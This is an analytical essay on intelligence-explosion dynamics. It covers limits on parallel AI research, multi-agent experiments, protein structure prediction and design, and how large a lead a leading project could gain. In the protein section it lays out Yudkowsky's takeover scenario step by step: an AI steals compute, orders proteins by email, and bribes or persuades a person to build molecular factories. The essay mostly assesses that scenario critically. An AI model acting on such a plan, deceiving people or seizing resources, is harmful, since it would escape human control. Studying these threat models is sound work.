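Trammell's model is about how much can happen during a round. A manufacturer that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods by doing everything twice. Research is different, because a second copy of the same discovery is worthless. Trammell explained that more researchers speed up progress only if somebody can divide the research into different useful tasks and combine the results.

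Standard growth models allow for some of this. With λ at 0.8, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of progress by 74% rather than 100%. But these models have no maximum pace, and about 5,600 times as many researchers would make progress a thousand times as fast. Trammell found the lack of a maximum implausible because of cases like his robot factory.

He therefore added another input, parallelization technology, which covers whatever allows many researchers to divide, carry out, coordinate and combine their work. A simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a factory at once is one example. Another is software for running teams of AI agents, which Anthropic has developed. Let R be the research inputs available and P the amount that current parallelization technology can put to use. Effective research is then

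E = min(R, P)

If a company has a million AI researchers but can coordinate only 10,000, the other 990,000 add nothing. Trammell thought that P had usually grown fast enough in the past that a shortage of researchers was the more important limit. Historical data are therefore little help in estimating how quickly P could grow if faster growth were needed.

He gave two reasons why P is limited in AI research. One is that extra chips do not reduce the serial depth of experiments, a version of what Yudkowsky called serial causal depth. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives other examples of inherently serial problems, including physical systems and decisions made in sequence. The other is that a company cannot avoid the wait by trying everything at once. Even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions.

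The other reason is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they make different plans, learn from one another's results and spread out over the promising directions. This should be easier for AIs than for people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expected a large one-time jump in P when AIs replace human researchers. After that, researchers have to keep improving the methods of coordination, which is a research problem with the same limits.

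### Three cases

The outcome in Trammell's model depends on how fast P grows. If P keeps up with research inputs, an explosion that would have happened without the constraint still happens. If P grows more slowly than research inputs but faster than technology, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If P grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

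An invented example shows how much these cases differ. It uses the earlier growth equation, with E in place of R and both λ and β equal to 0.8. Research inputs grow as A^1.5, and software would improve threefold in the first year if nothing accelerated. The table shows how many years software takes to improve by a given factor.

| How parallelization technology grows | 10-fold | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
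|---|---|---|---|
| As A^1.5 or faster | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| As A^1.25 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| As A | 2.1 | 6.3 | 12.6 |

The cases are hard to tell apart at first. The tenfold improvement takes between 1.4 and 2.1 years, and errors in the data could easily obscure a difference that small. By the millionfold improvement, the slowest case takes more than five times as long as the fastest.

Ord's minimum round length would also change the top row. In that row, software that has already improved a millionfold doubles every 22 hours, which is faster than anyone could train and test a large new model. Unless single rounds brought enormous gains, the acceleration would have stopped well before that point. A company can face both limits at once, because one concerns how long a round takes and the other concerns how much work fits into it.

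Trammell considered parallelization one of the quantities that determine whether and when an explosion happens, and one that researchers had barely studied. He did not conclude that it would prevent an explosion, or even necessarily delay it.

### Better researchers instead of more

In most models of self-improvement, progress accelerates mainly because the number of AI researchers grows. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares efficiency gains to population growth, because they let the same chips run more researchers. In its model, giving AI a wider range of abilities raises the limit on what research could achieve but adds no labour. Without efficiency gains, the number of AI researchers stays fixed and growth can't remain exponential. If P stops extra researchers from being useful, a model like this loses its main source of acceleration.

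Trammell listed several ways in which AI could speed up research without an increase in the number of AIs. Each AI could become more intelligent much faster than people can, and could likewise develop better research taste, meaning better judgement about which experiments to run. AI models would presumably not leave a company to start a competitor, and according to some growth models this would help technological development a great deal. AI teams could also become more varied than human ones, though at present they are much less varied. Trammell thought that even if every copy of a model were as clever as Einstein, a hundred of them might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together, because the copies share biases. He expected further training to produce more diverse AIs eventually.

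*TasteVal* (2026) tries to measure research taste by comparing AI systems with human experts. It applies the results to a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, in which better taste alone could make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. This requires the responsiveness of research effort to capability to exceed 0.154 per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *TasteVal* calls its calculations naive extrapolations. They assume that taste improves as quickly in real frontier research as on the test, and that AI directs all the experiments in a fully automated laboratory.

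Better taste would help with both of the limits Trammell described, since a researcher who chooses well needs fewer experiments and wastes less of other people's work. But it does not shorten the training runs that are still necessary. In Ord's terms, taste increases the gain per round or lets researchers skip some rounds, which could make progress very fast even if the remaining rounds never get shorter.

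### Experiments with groups of agents

Trammell suggested measuring P by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. Several published experiments come close to this.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) covers the largest range of group sizes, up to about 100 agents. When the agents worked independently, the first 20 achieved between 60% and 94% of the gain from 100, depending on the task. Between 10 and 20 agents, each extra agent added 1.27% to the score when the agents were divided into teams, compared with 0.64% when they weren't. The best arrangement for 100 agents was somewhere between a single large team and 100 separate agents. This supports Trammell's idea that P depends on how people organise the work, and that better organisation can raise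 it.

Organising agents to work together can also make their results worse. In *AReaL-RSI*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) had groups of four agents try to write faster programs for graphics chips. Agents that shared findings wrote faster programs than independent agents in five of seven comparisons, but slower ones in the other two, by 13% and 31%. Agents that also had specialised roles wrote the fastest programs in all seven, with running times 1.9% to 27.5% shorter than those of independent agents. Zhou and colleagues did not repeat the runs to check for chance differences or measure how the results change with more agents.

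In other tests, the benefit of extra agents varied from task to task, and adding them could be expensive. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents scored 21% higher than one on a programming contest problem, but did no better at training a small language model, the closest of the paper's four tasks to AI research. *AgentRxiv* (2025) ran three automated laboratories in parallel. They reached higher accuracy sooner than a single laboratory, but cost $280 instead of $92 and sometimes duplicated one another's experiments. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) gave a single coding agent and a group the same budget. The group stayed clearly ahead on only one task, and each set-up was run only once.

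Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a much bigger effort on NanoGPT, in which two AI agents spent two weeks trying to reduce the number of training steps the model needs. These steps have to follow one another, so reducing their number directly reduces the serial depth of training. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours of chip time, the record had fallen from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a 2% reduction. The agents beat the best human result, but the gain was small for so many experiments. Prime Intellect did not compare larger and smaller groups, so a tenth of the runs might have achieved nearly as much.

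Most of these experiments can't distinguish between two explanations for a disappointing result, a problem Trammell warned about. A hundred agents may do little better than 20 because they get in one another's way, or because 20 have already found most of what there is to find. One solution is to keep the total amount of work the same and compare, for instance, 100 agents working for one day with 10 agents working for ten days. If the smaller group gets further, some of the work probably has to happen in sequence.

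*AIRA_2* (2026) addresses this choice with a formula that predicts a research system's performance from the number of agents and the time they have. The formula fits the data closely, but its designers built in diminishing returns and a maximum score of 100, so the fit is weak evidence about whether real research has an upper limit.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares long sessions with repeated independent attempts. If someone makes ten times as many independent attempts, the odds are ten to one that the best of them beats the best of the smaller batch. This gives a baseline for judging whether agents benefit from building on their earlier work. In tests of four agent systems, extra computation kept improving the solutions, but long sessions eventually lost their advantage over fresh attempts. Similarly, on one problem in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, a team that periodically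 discarded its working history finished 15% ahead of agents that kept theirs. Current agents therefore seem to use long stretches of serial time poorly, and a better memory might help them more than a larger team.

Studying how past discoveries depended on one another would also help. If improvements to NanoGPT work equally well in any order, different people could have found them at the same time, but if each works only in combination with earlier ones, people probably had to find them in sequence.

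Much larger groups of agents already work on mathematics. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a four-day run on the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluid flow. The run would have cost a customer several million dollars. According to the paper, such runs are most suitable for fields where a machine can check the result and research needs no laboratory and little computing. Training methods for frontier models don't fit that description, because checking them takes a great deal of computing. The paper also describes a risk that developers in AI research might struggle to evaluate one set of changes before those changes enable the next.

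### Reporting generation times

Ord suggested that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The figures companies publish now, such as agent-workdays and lines of code, do not measure how long a round takes.

Growth rates can't replace this information. If an AI improved by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, it would be about 310 times as capable after a year. With rounds of a fixed length there would be no asymptote, although many people would take the rising growth rate as a sign that one was approaching. Doubling times have the same problem, because they can shrink towards zero even if rounds stay the same length and each achieves more than the last.

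METR's best-known measure, the length of tasks that an AI can complete, can also be misleading. Ord compared it to the average time a machine runs before it fails. If an AI stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the benchmark, its time horizon would be infinite, but it might still be slow, expensive or bad at other things.

Ord also warned that measurements over a limited period can neither prove nor rule out that growth will reach an asymptote. Generation times could still show whether rounds are getting shorter or have stopped shortening. If a company's training rounds fell from six months to three and stayed there while its AI workforce grew tenfold, that would be good evidence of a minimum round length. The gain per round would then show whether the additional researchers were making each round more productive.

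## Protein structure prediction as a test of the way around slow physical work

The fast route from existing laboratories to new physical tools in the 2013 report goes through proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Cells make proteins with ribosomes, molecular machines that read a genetic sequence and join the amino acids in the right order. Yudkowsky described how an AI might use custom-made proteins to avoid depending on human factories:

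1. The AI rewrites its own software and buys or steals time on existing computers until these quick improvements run out.
2. By then it is intelligent enough to predict protein structures.
3. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours.
4. It uses the proteins to build a better equivalent of the ribosome, a molecular factory.
5. Soon it has molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things with molecular precision, and begins to make much faster processors.

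Yudkowsky's central claim was that if thinking alone can solve protein structure prediction, then molecular nanotechnology "is liable to follow very soon thereafter". He noted in a footnote that some of the best predictions of the time came from Foldit, an online project that pooled the guesses of volunteers. He took this as a sign that better thinking would help.

Yudkowsky repeated the scenario in *AGI Ruin* in 2022, adding a person whom the AI bribes or persuades to mix the proteins in a beaker. By then DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had built AlphaFold 2. Yudkowsky wrote that critics used to ask how he knew that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, but that they now asked less often. *Contra EY*, which quotes the passage, disputes that an AI could carry out such a plan without trial and error.

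### How much a fast mind can learn from little data

The scenario relies on an AI learning a great deal from data that people have already collected. Yudkowsky illustrated this idea in *That Alien Message*, a short story from May 2008. It is set on an Earth where minds like Einstein's are common, and begins when the stars start to flicker in a code, one bit a second. After six weeks people have about four million bits, which form a single picture of a world with different physics. The next picture arrives ten years later. From a handful of pictures, people on Earth work out much of that world's physics, and they eventually conclude that its slow, rather dim inhabitants are simulating Earth's universe. They then gain access to the inhabitants' internet, solve their equivalent of protein folding, and trick one of them into mixing some vials that came in the post. This takes three days in the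 inhabitants' time, which is half a billion years inside the simulation.

Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, as one hypothesis among others, by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple. He agreed that there is a theoretical limit, since one bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. Even so, twenty ideally informative bits could pick out one hypothesis from a million equally likely ones.

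However, bits are that informative only if they come from observations for which the hypotheses predict different things. Newton's and Einstein's predictions for a falling apple differ by roughly one part in a billion, which is far too little for a webcam to detect. Yudkowsky claimed only that the superintelligence would think of general relativity. It might, but it could not tell from the video which theory was right, and someone who wants to build something often needs to know that.

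Data also matter more in the story than the moral suggests. After spending ten years on each of the first two pictures, the people have to make a major revision to their leading theory when they see the third. Later, they read the inhabitants' physics papers and learn more from the experiments than the inhabitants had. Even with half a billion years to think, they use measurements that somebody else made. The AI Yudkowsky described in 2013 would also rely on other people's measurements, with all of modern science to read.

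### What AlphaFold needed

AlphaFold 2 first competed at CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of amino acids close to their correct positions. According to DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), the system's median score was 92.4, and the contest's co-founder informally considered a score of about 90 to be as good as an experimental result. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, reported a median error of 0.96 ångströms for the protein's backbone, which is less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. AlphaFold 2 largely solved structure prediction for single proteins.

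Yudkowsky was right that better algorithms would solve protein structure prediction. In his scenario, an AI solves it after using up its quick self-improvements, but DeepMind needed only a specialised neural network, which took about eleven days to train on 128 cores of Google's AI chips. Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate who was then president of the Royal Society, said the advance had come decades before many people in the field would have predicted.

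But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, rather than working structures out from first principles. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* states that scientists have been adding to these measurements since the mid-1950s, and Jumper and colleagues wrote that a single structure can take months or years of work. *PDBe and PDBe‐KB* cites an estimate that measuring everything in the archive again would cost about $19 billion, and states that AlphaFold would have been impossible without the archive.

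AlphaFold also drew on billions of protein sequences from living things. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves, so comparing related sequences gives clues to the shape. When AlphaFold had fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare, its accuracy fell substantially. Researchers had long tried to calculate structures from physics alone, which would have required no archive. By around 2010, according to *Starting at Go*, it was becoming clear that this approach would not reach atomic accuracy without a revolutionary advance such as quantum computing.

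CASP14 still gives some support to Yudkowsky's view that people infer too little from their evidence. The other teams had access to the same public archive, but the best of them made errors about three times as large as AlphaFold's. Jumper and colleagues also got more out of the archive by having one version of the network predict about 350,000 structures, then using its most confident predictions to help train a more accurate version. A much better learner might have needed far fewer than 170,000 measurements, but AlphaFold does not show how few. In a field without such an archive, somebody would first have to collect one.

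### From prediction to design

Structure prediction starts with a protein's sequence and finds its shape, while protein design starts with a function and finds a sequence that will perform it. The usual test of design is binding, in which a new protein has to attach to a chosen target, as many medicines do. Laboratories make the designed proteins, check which ones bind, and report the share that do as the hit rate.

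Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes one of the largest tests. Anthropic gave its Claude models long instructions, powerful chips and public design programs, and let them work for 24 or 48 hours at a time. According to Shanehsazzadeh's *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (2026), the instructions did not tell the models where a binder should attach to its target or what sequence to use. The models found binders for 14 of 15 targets, with a hit rate about twice the 10 to 15% typical of such projects.

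In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced that general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), adds that in the test of new binders, specialised models still supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected the candidates for laboratory testing. The hit rate was below the 19% reported for RFdiffusion, an earlier specialised design program.

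Newer specialised programs have done much better on some targets. *SeedProteo* (2025) and *ProteoCraft* (2026) report hit rates of 70% or more, though *ProteoCraft* did worse with a different type of protein and target. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) describes work on GM2A, a protein involved in a rare inherited disease, for which an earlier attempt with 30 designs had found no binders.

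| Source | Target | Designs tested | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ProteoCraft* | PD-L1 | 35 | 83% |
| *SeedProteo* | Two drug targets | Not given | 70–80% |
| *ProteoCraft* | IFNAR2 | 9 | 44% |
| Anthropic | 15 targets | 1,320 | 27% |
| 凤凰网, on GPT-6.2 | Five targets | 322 | 11% |
| *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* | GM2A, stronger binders only | 89 | 7% |

These rates are not directly comparable, because the targets differ in difficulty and the laboratories defined a hit differently. Even within Anthropic's test, the rate for individual targets ranged from 0 to 90%.

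A 27% success rate is more than enough to produce a single part. If each design had an independent 27% chance of working, the chance of 30 designs all failing would be less than one in ten thousand. In practice, failures cluster by target. None of Anthropic's 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, which has a smooth surface with little to hold on to, was confirmed to bind it.

A molecular factory needs many parts that work together. A bacterial ribosome has more than fifty proteins and three RNA molecules. Suppose a much simpler machine has ten parts, and each design works with probability p. The probability that all ten work at the first attempt is p¹⁰. This is about 1 in 490,000 at a hit rate of 27%, and about 16% at a hit rate of 83%. A machine with a hundred parts would need a hit rate of 99.3% to have an even chance of working at the first attempt.

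The designer can avoid such odds by testing several versions of each part and keeping the ones that work, but then it has to wait for the results. If it needs the first generation of machines to make the second, as in *That Alien Message*, it also has to wait at each stage. Yudkowsky and *Contra EY* therefore disagree partly about how close to 100% a superintelligence could get the success rate of its designs before its first order. Hit rates for binders are an optimistic guide, because a part in a factory has to do more than bind. It may have to move, release what it holds, or act at the right moment. AlphaFold 2 was also much weaker on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with other chains, which is common in large complexes.

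The mail-order step, at least, already works. Twist Bioscience's *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders* reports that the company produced and tested 1,260 designs in less than three weeks. If a specialist took eight weeks to design binders for a target and testing took three, a round lasted eleven weeks. Cutting design to two days shortens the round to 23 days, making it about 3.3 times faster. Instant design would save only two more days.

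### Molecular factories and medicines in late 2026

Six years after CASP14, protein structure prediction has not led to molecular manufacturing. Designed enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, are among the closest things to it. The University of Manchester's *Manchester helps validate AI protein design breakthrough* describes tests of AI-designed enzymes for a key step in making the HIV drug lenacapavir. In October, UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) introduced a program called RFD4-Proteina. In a few days, a doctoral student used it to design a pesticide-degrading enzyme that worked many times better than his previous best, which had taken months to design. But each of these enzymes does one chemical job, while Yudkowsky's factory would have to make many different things on instruction, including parts for better factories.

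Medicine has got further, though protein design is an early stage of the work. UW Medicine lists antivenom treatments and a vaccine among the results of computational protein design. Anthropic's binders are small proteins of a type that is not a standard kind of drug, and the company noted that even for standard kinds, a strong binder is only the first step. It also attributed many of the delays in drug development to policy and operations, not science. The later steps include trials in people, where serial time is hard to avoid because finding out how patients are doing after a year takes a year.

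Taken literally, Yudkowsky's conditional has held up poorly, because people solved protein structure prediction and nanotechnology did not follow soon after. But he was writing about an AI far more intelligent than any person, for which prediction would be one achievement among many. AlphaFold can predict structures but cannot plan a factory, so its record does not show what such an AI could build with the same predictions.

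A specialised program solved structure prediction without the other abilities the AI in the scenario would need, so its success is little evidence of how hard the later steps are. This removes a reason for confidence in the scenario, which treats solving structure prediction as a sign that the AI has become capable enough for the rest of the plan. The case that thinking can replace physical work also looks weaker, because its main example depended on decades of laboratory measurements.

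### Mathematics and laboratory science

Yudkowsky contrasted mathematicians, who need only think, with astronomers, who have to wait for telescopes. He wondered whether mathematics was therefore advancing much faster than other human endeavours or at about the same pace, and left the question open. His contrast suggests another test of whether waiting for the physical world seriously limits research. If it does, AI should speed up mathematics first.

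AI systems proved major open results in mathematics in 2026. In August, Anthropic reported that every month AI was solving several of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, some of which had been open for decades. It added that most recent discoveries with AI were in areas where checking a result is relatively fast. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) likewise attributed biology's slower gains to its dependence on laboratory work.

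Biology did advance over the same period, but mostly through improvements to known methods. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had made a standard procedure for copying DNA 79 times as efficient over several rounds of experiments. A cheaper recipe for making proteins followed in February 2026, and the binders from Claude followed in August. These results are useful, but none is comparable to settling a famous open question.

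Waiting for experiments is only part of the explanation. Developers can train an AI on mathematics by having a computer check its answers as often as they like, while checking an answer in biology may require a laboratory test. AI may therefore have become better at mathematics than at biology, in which case giving it instant experiments would not immediately close the gap. The difficulty of checking answers in biology both slows the research and leaves the AI with less to learn from.

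Some laboratory delays also have little to do with the speed of physical processes. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw files from two instruments that chemists use to identify a compound and measure its purity. The measurements take about three and ten minutes. Claude worked on both analyses at once and finished them in 23 and 19 minutes, and its results closely matched the laboratory's. The laboratory's report had arrived four days after the first measurement, because its chemists take samples one at a time and have other work. In this case Yudkowsky's guess was correct, and people were much slower than the instruments.

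### Automated laboratories and simulation

Robots can remove some of the remaining delay. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, where GPT-5 chose experiments aimed at making proteins more cheaply in a mixture of cell machinery, without living cells. Robots carried out the experiments, and GPT-5 used the results to choose the next round. In six rounds the laboratory tested more than 36,000 recipes, the best of which cut the production cost by 40% from the previous record.

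That is about 6,000 recipes a round, far more than people could have prepared by hand, but there were still few rounds. OpenAI wrote that setting the record took three rounds and two months, while Scientific American reported two months for all 36,000 tests. A round therefore lasted between ten and twenty days, even though scientists can measure the result of such a reaction the same day. Most of the delay was probably in preparing and running the work, so there is room to shorten it. With one-day rounds, the whole project would have taken about a week.

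The laboratory still needed people to handle the chemicals and improve procedures. The recipes were also tuned to a single protein. The Decoder reported that when the researchers tried them on twelve others, only six were detectable with a common method. Optimising production for another protein may require another set of experiments, which would limit how much work an AI can save by learning from the first set.

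*Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) shows the value of repeated laboratory testing. AI agents designed aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold up and bind to a target, and received laboratory results after each round. For the blood-clotting protein thrombin, none of the 167 designs in the first round worked, largely because of an avoidable fault in how the researchers had assembled the strands. By the third round, 42% of 311 designs worked. For myoglobin, a muscle protein, the hit rate was 10% in the first round, 4% in the second and 34% in the third. It fell in the second round because an added check excluded strands that stuck to the test material instead of the target. The agents also had software that predicts how DNA folds, which could screen out badly folded strands. But the software had no information about the target, so it could not replace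 laboratory testing.

A complete simulation would include the target, but accurate simulations take an enormous amount of computation. With a standard high-accuracy method in quantum chemistry, computation grows roughly with the seventh power of the system's size, so doubling the size multiplies it by about 128. Faster thinking does not reduce the computation required unless it leads to a better method.

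Predicting how proteins fold once looked hopeless. In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a typical protein could take 10³⁰⁰ different shapes, and trying them all would take longer than the age of the universe. AlphaFold avoids this search because it has learned which shapes are likely. A superintelligence could find similar shortcuts for molecular machines, and an approximation that takes little computation may be enough to design one that works.

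Such shortcuts can also help scientists get more from existing measurements. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) describes an atlas of 1.1 billion predicted protein structures, several thousand for each one that scientists have measured. Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool found in *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) that researchers were using AlphaFold's predictions to measure new structures faster. Both uses depend on a stock of measured proteins, most of them from living things. No such stock exists for molecular factories, so an AI trying to learn how they behave would have to rely on simulation and related molecules until it had built and tested some.

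## What the limits do to the size and permanence of a lead

A superintelligence that had to build and test its molecular machines would give its rivals time to catch up. How much this helped them would depend on how far behind they were. In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky described how a project only seven days ahead of its nearest competitor might become able to shut down, confine or restrict any rival it wished, which would make it a singleton.

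### Local and global takeoff

Yudkowsky began by asking why the most advanced economy wasn't pulling ever further ahead of the others, if knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge. His explanation was that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by 3%, because China could easily import what other countries had already worked out. Early humans, by contrast, left chimpanzees ever further behind, because the genes behind their improvements never reached chimpanzees.

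He then described two extremes, a local takeoff in which one project pulls away from the rest and a global takeoff in which many projects advance together.

| | Local takeoff | Global takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | So varied that AIs can't share improvements cheaply | Similar enough for AIs to trade code and algorithms |
| Secrecy | Leading projects publish little | Developers earn more by selling an innovation than by hoarding it |
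| Number of projects | Few | Very many |
| Source of progress | One AI improving itself, starting from an algorithm nobody else has | The whole economy of AIs and researchers |
| Very large AIs | Stay unified as they add hardware | Split into parts with their own goals |
| Leads | A late spike in ability turns seven days into a gulf | Nobody solves 90% of a hard problem before somebody else has solved 88% |

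The global version draws on the views of Robin Hanson, who expected successful methods to displace most of the incompatible designs of the time. His essay *Shared AI Wins* is part of his long debate with Yudkowsky. In *Superintelligence 7*, a set of notes for an online reading group, Katja Grace (2014) quoted Hanson's recollection that in nine years as an AI researcher he had never seen a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices, and that getting many details right mattered more. If he is right, a single secret is unlikely to put one project far ahead of the others.

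Yudkowsky leaned towards a local takeoff, mainly because he expected very large returns from self-improvement. He thought that if the returns were large enough, the other conditions would hardly matter. In an example he considered too extreme to be plausible, someone finds a trick that produces superintelligence within five seconds. A rival is unlikely to find it in that time, and the finder has no reason to sell it, even for a billion dollars. But he took a global takeoff more seriously because of Hanson's argument and the example of open-source chess programs, which had improved faster because their developers shared ideas.

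By 2026 designs had converged, as Hanson expected, and the leading companies all train large language models in broadly similar ways. But there are few such companies, and they keep much of their research secret, as in the local version. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's assessment. The seven-day lead depends on a late spike in ability, which has not happened so far.

### Races that the winner takes

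States might compete for such a lead. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman 2009) had compared AI with nuclear weapons, and in a 2011 abstract Shulman and Armstrong developed the comparison into an argument about arms races. They did not expect AI weapons such as drones to upset the balance between major powers, because a state that lagged slightly could still deter an attack with older weapons. They worried instead about how fast research would move once an intelligence explosion began. A rival a few months behind might then be many generations behind in technology, and a gap that large is much more likely than a single generation to let the leader safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival.

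Shulman and Armstrong thought leads of months or years were realistic. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The Soviet Union ended the American monopoly after only four years, partly because it had spies in the Manhattan Project. Shulman and Armstrong thought an AI leader could keep its monopoly at far lower cost than the United States would have faced to keep its own.

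Shulman and Armstrong named the right quantities to compare, the leader's own growth and the spread of technology to others, but the abstract contains no estimate of either. It also leaves out experiments, data and manufacturing as limits on growth. They wrote that AI research needs only skilled people and computing hardware, while a bomb needs rare materials and large equipment that inspectors can recognise. This contrast is weaker now because frontier AI also needs data centres large enough for outside researchers to track.

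*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race mathematically. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

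If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team settles on

s = μ / (e × n)

or on full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams and both μ and e at 1, s is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams are only half as hostile, both can afford full safety.

The winner in this model takes everything, whether it is ahead by a year or by a minute. Armstrong and colleagues explicitly assumed a very powerful first AI, so their paper is not evidence that a lead would be decisive, but it does show why the question matters. If a team that comes second can catch up later, losing does it less harm, which has the same effect as a lower e, and the teams can take more care. However, a clear lead improves safety in the model too. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader can set its safety at its margin over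 the runner-up divided by e, so a close race leaves little room for precautions.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) considered the speed of takeoff together with the size of the gap between projects. According to Grace's summary, his historical examples showed leading projects a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A takeoff lasting a few weeks would be shorter than most such gaps, while one lasting decades would leave time for several projects to go through it at once. Bostrom added that a project that starts its takeoff slightly later could still be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence, depending on the shape of the growth curve.

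### The arithmetic of a three-month lead

Suppose two projects follow the same path, one three months behind the other. If A(t) is the leader's capability after t months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

A(t) / A(t − 3)

If two projects follow the same growth path three months apart, exponential growth keeps the ratio of their capabilities constant at 2^(3/T), where T is the doubling time in months. If capability grows as 1/(time remaining), it reaches infinity on a definite date, and the ratio rises without limit as the leader approaches that date. When the leader has one month left, the follower has four, so the leader is four times as capable. With linear growth, the ratio falls toward 1 because three months of progress become a smaller and smaller part of the total.

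| Path | When | Leader's capability relative to follower's |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year | At any time | 1.19× |
| Doubling every month | At any time | 8× |
| 1/(time remaining) | One month left | 4× |
| 1/(time remaining) | A tenth of a month left | 31× |
| Linear, adding the starting level every year | After 1 year | 1.14× |
| Linear, adding the starting level every year | After 10 years | 1.02× |
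| From zero towards a ceiling, halving the distance every 3 months | After 6 months | 1.5× |
| From zero towards a ceiling, halving the distance every 3 months | After 2 years | 1.004× |

Hanson expected an economy with AI to take between a month and a year to double, so the first two rows also cover his scenario. He could accept an eightfold ratio between two isolated projects and still expect no single winner, because he did not expect projects to be isolated.

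If rounds of improvement have a minimum length and each brings the same percentage gain, growth eventually becomes exponential. The ratio between the two projects' capabilities then stops rising, and it falls once they approach a common ceiling. The peak ratio depends very strongly on how much AI speeds up research. Suppose capability doubles every year at today's pace, and AI multiplies that pace by a constant factor for both projects.

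| Speed-up of research | Three months' lead in today's progress | Leader's capability relative to follower's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 1.2× |
| 2 | 6 months | 1.4× |
| 3.3 | 10 months | 1.8× |
| 10 | 2.5 years | 5.7× |
| 50 | 12.5 years | 5,800× |

METR estimated a factor of roughly 2 for Anthropic, the ten-week research cycle with three weeks of waiting has a ceiling of 3.3, and Yudkowsky guessed 50 for very fast researchers on ordinary computers. Three weeks of unavoidable waiting would therefore leave the leader less than twice as capable as its rival, instead of thousands of times as capable.

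For a seven-day lead to make the leader a thousand times more capable than its rival, the leader's capability would have to double every 17 hours. If each round of improvement takes at least a month, a week is at most about a quarter of a round, and the rival would start the same round before the leader had finished it.

Slow growth can still produce a large gap if the lead in time is long. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued by analogy with historical cases that a project could come to dominate without a sudden jump. If AI capability doubled every year, a four-year lead, like the one between the first American and Soviet atomic bombs, would make the leader 16 times as capable as its rival.

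So far the follower has learned nothing from the leader. Let imitation remove a fixed share of the gap every month, with the gap measured in doublings. The gap then settles at

doublings the leader gains per month / share of the gap removed per month

If the leader gains a fifth of a doubling every month and imitation removes a fifth of the gap each month, the gap settles at one doubling, and the leader stays twice as capable as its rivals. If imitation removes only a fiftieth of the gap, it settles at ten doublings, or a factor of about 1,000. Limits on research reduce the leader's monthly gain. Secrecy and incompatible designs, two of Yudkowsky's conditions for a local takeoff, reduce the share of the gap that imitation removes, so slower progress would not guarantee a small gap if the leader kept its discoveries to itself.

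### What the leader can do before rivals catch up

Being a thousand times better at research does not by itself give a project power over anyone. Grace pointed out that AI systems together could be more capable than all of humanity without anyone gaining a decisive advantage, because different people might control different copies.

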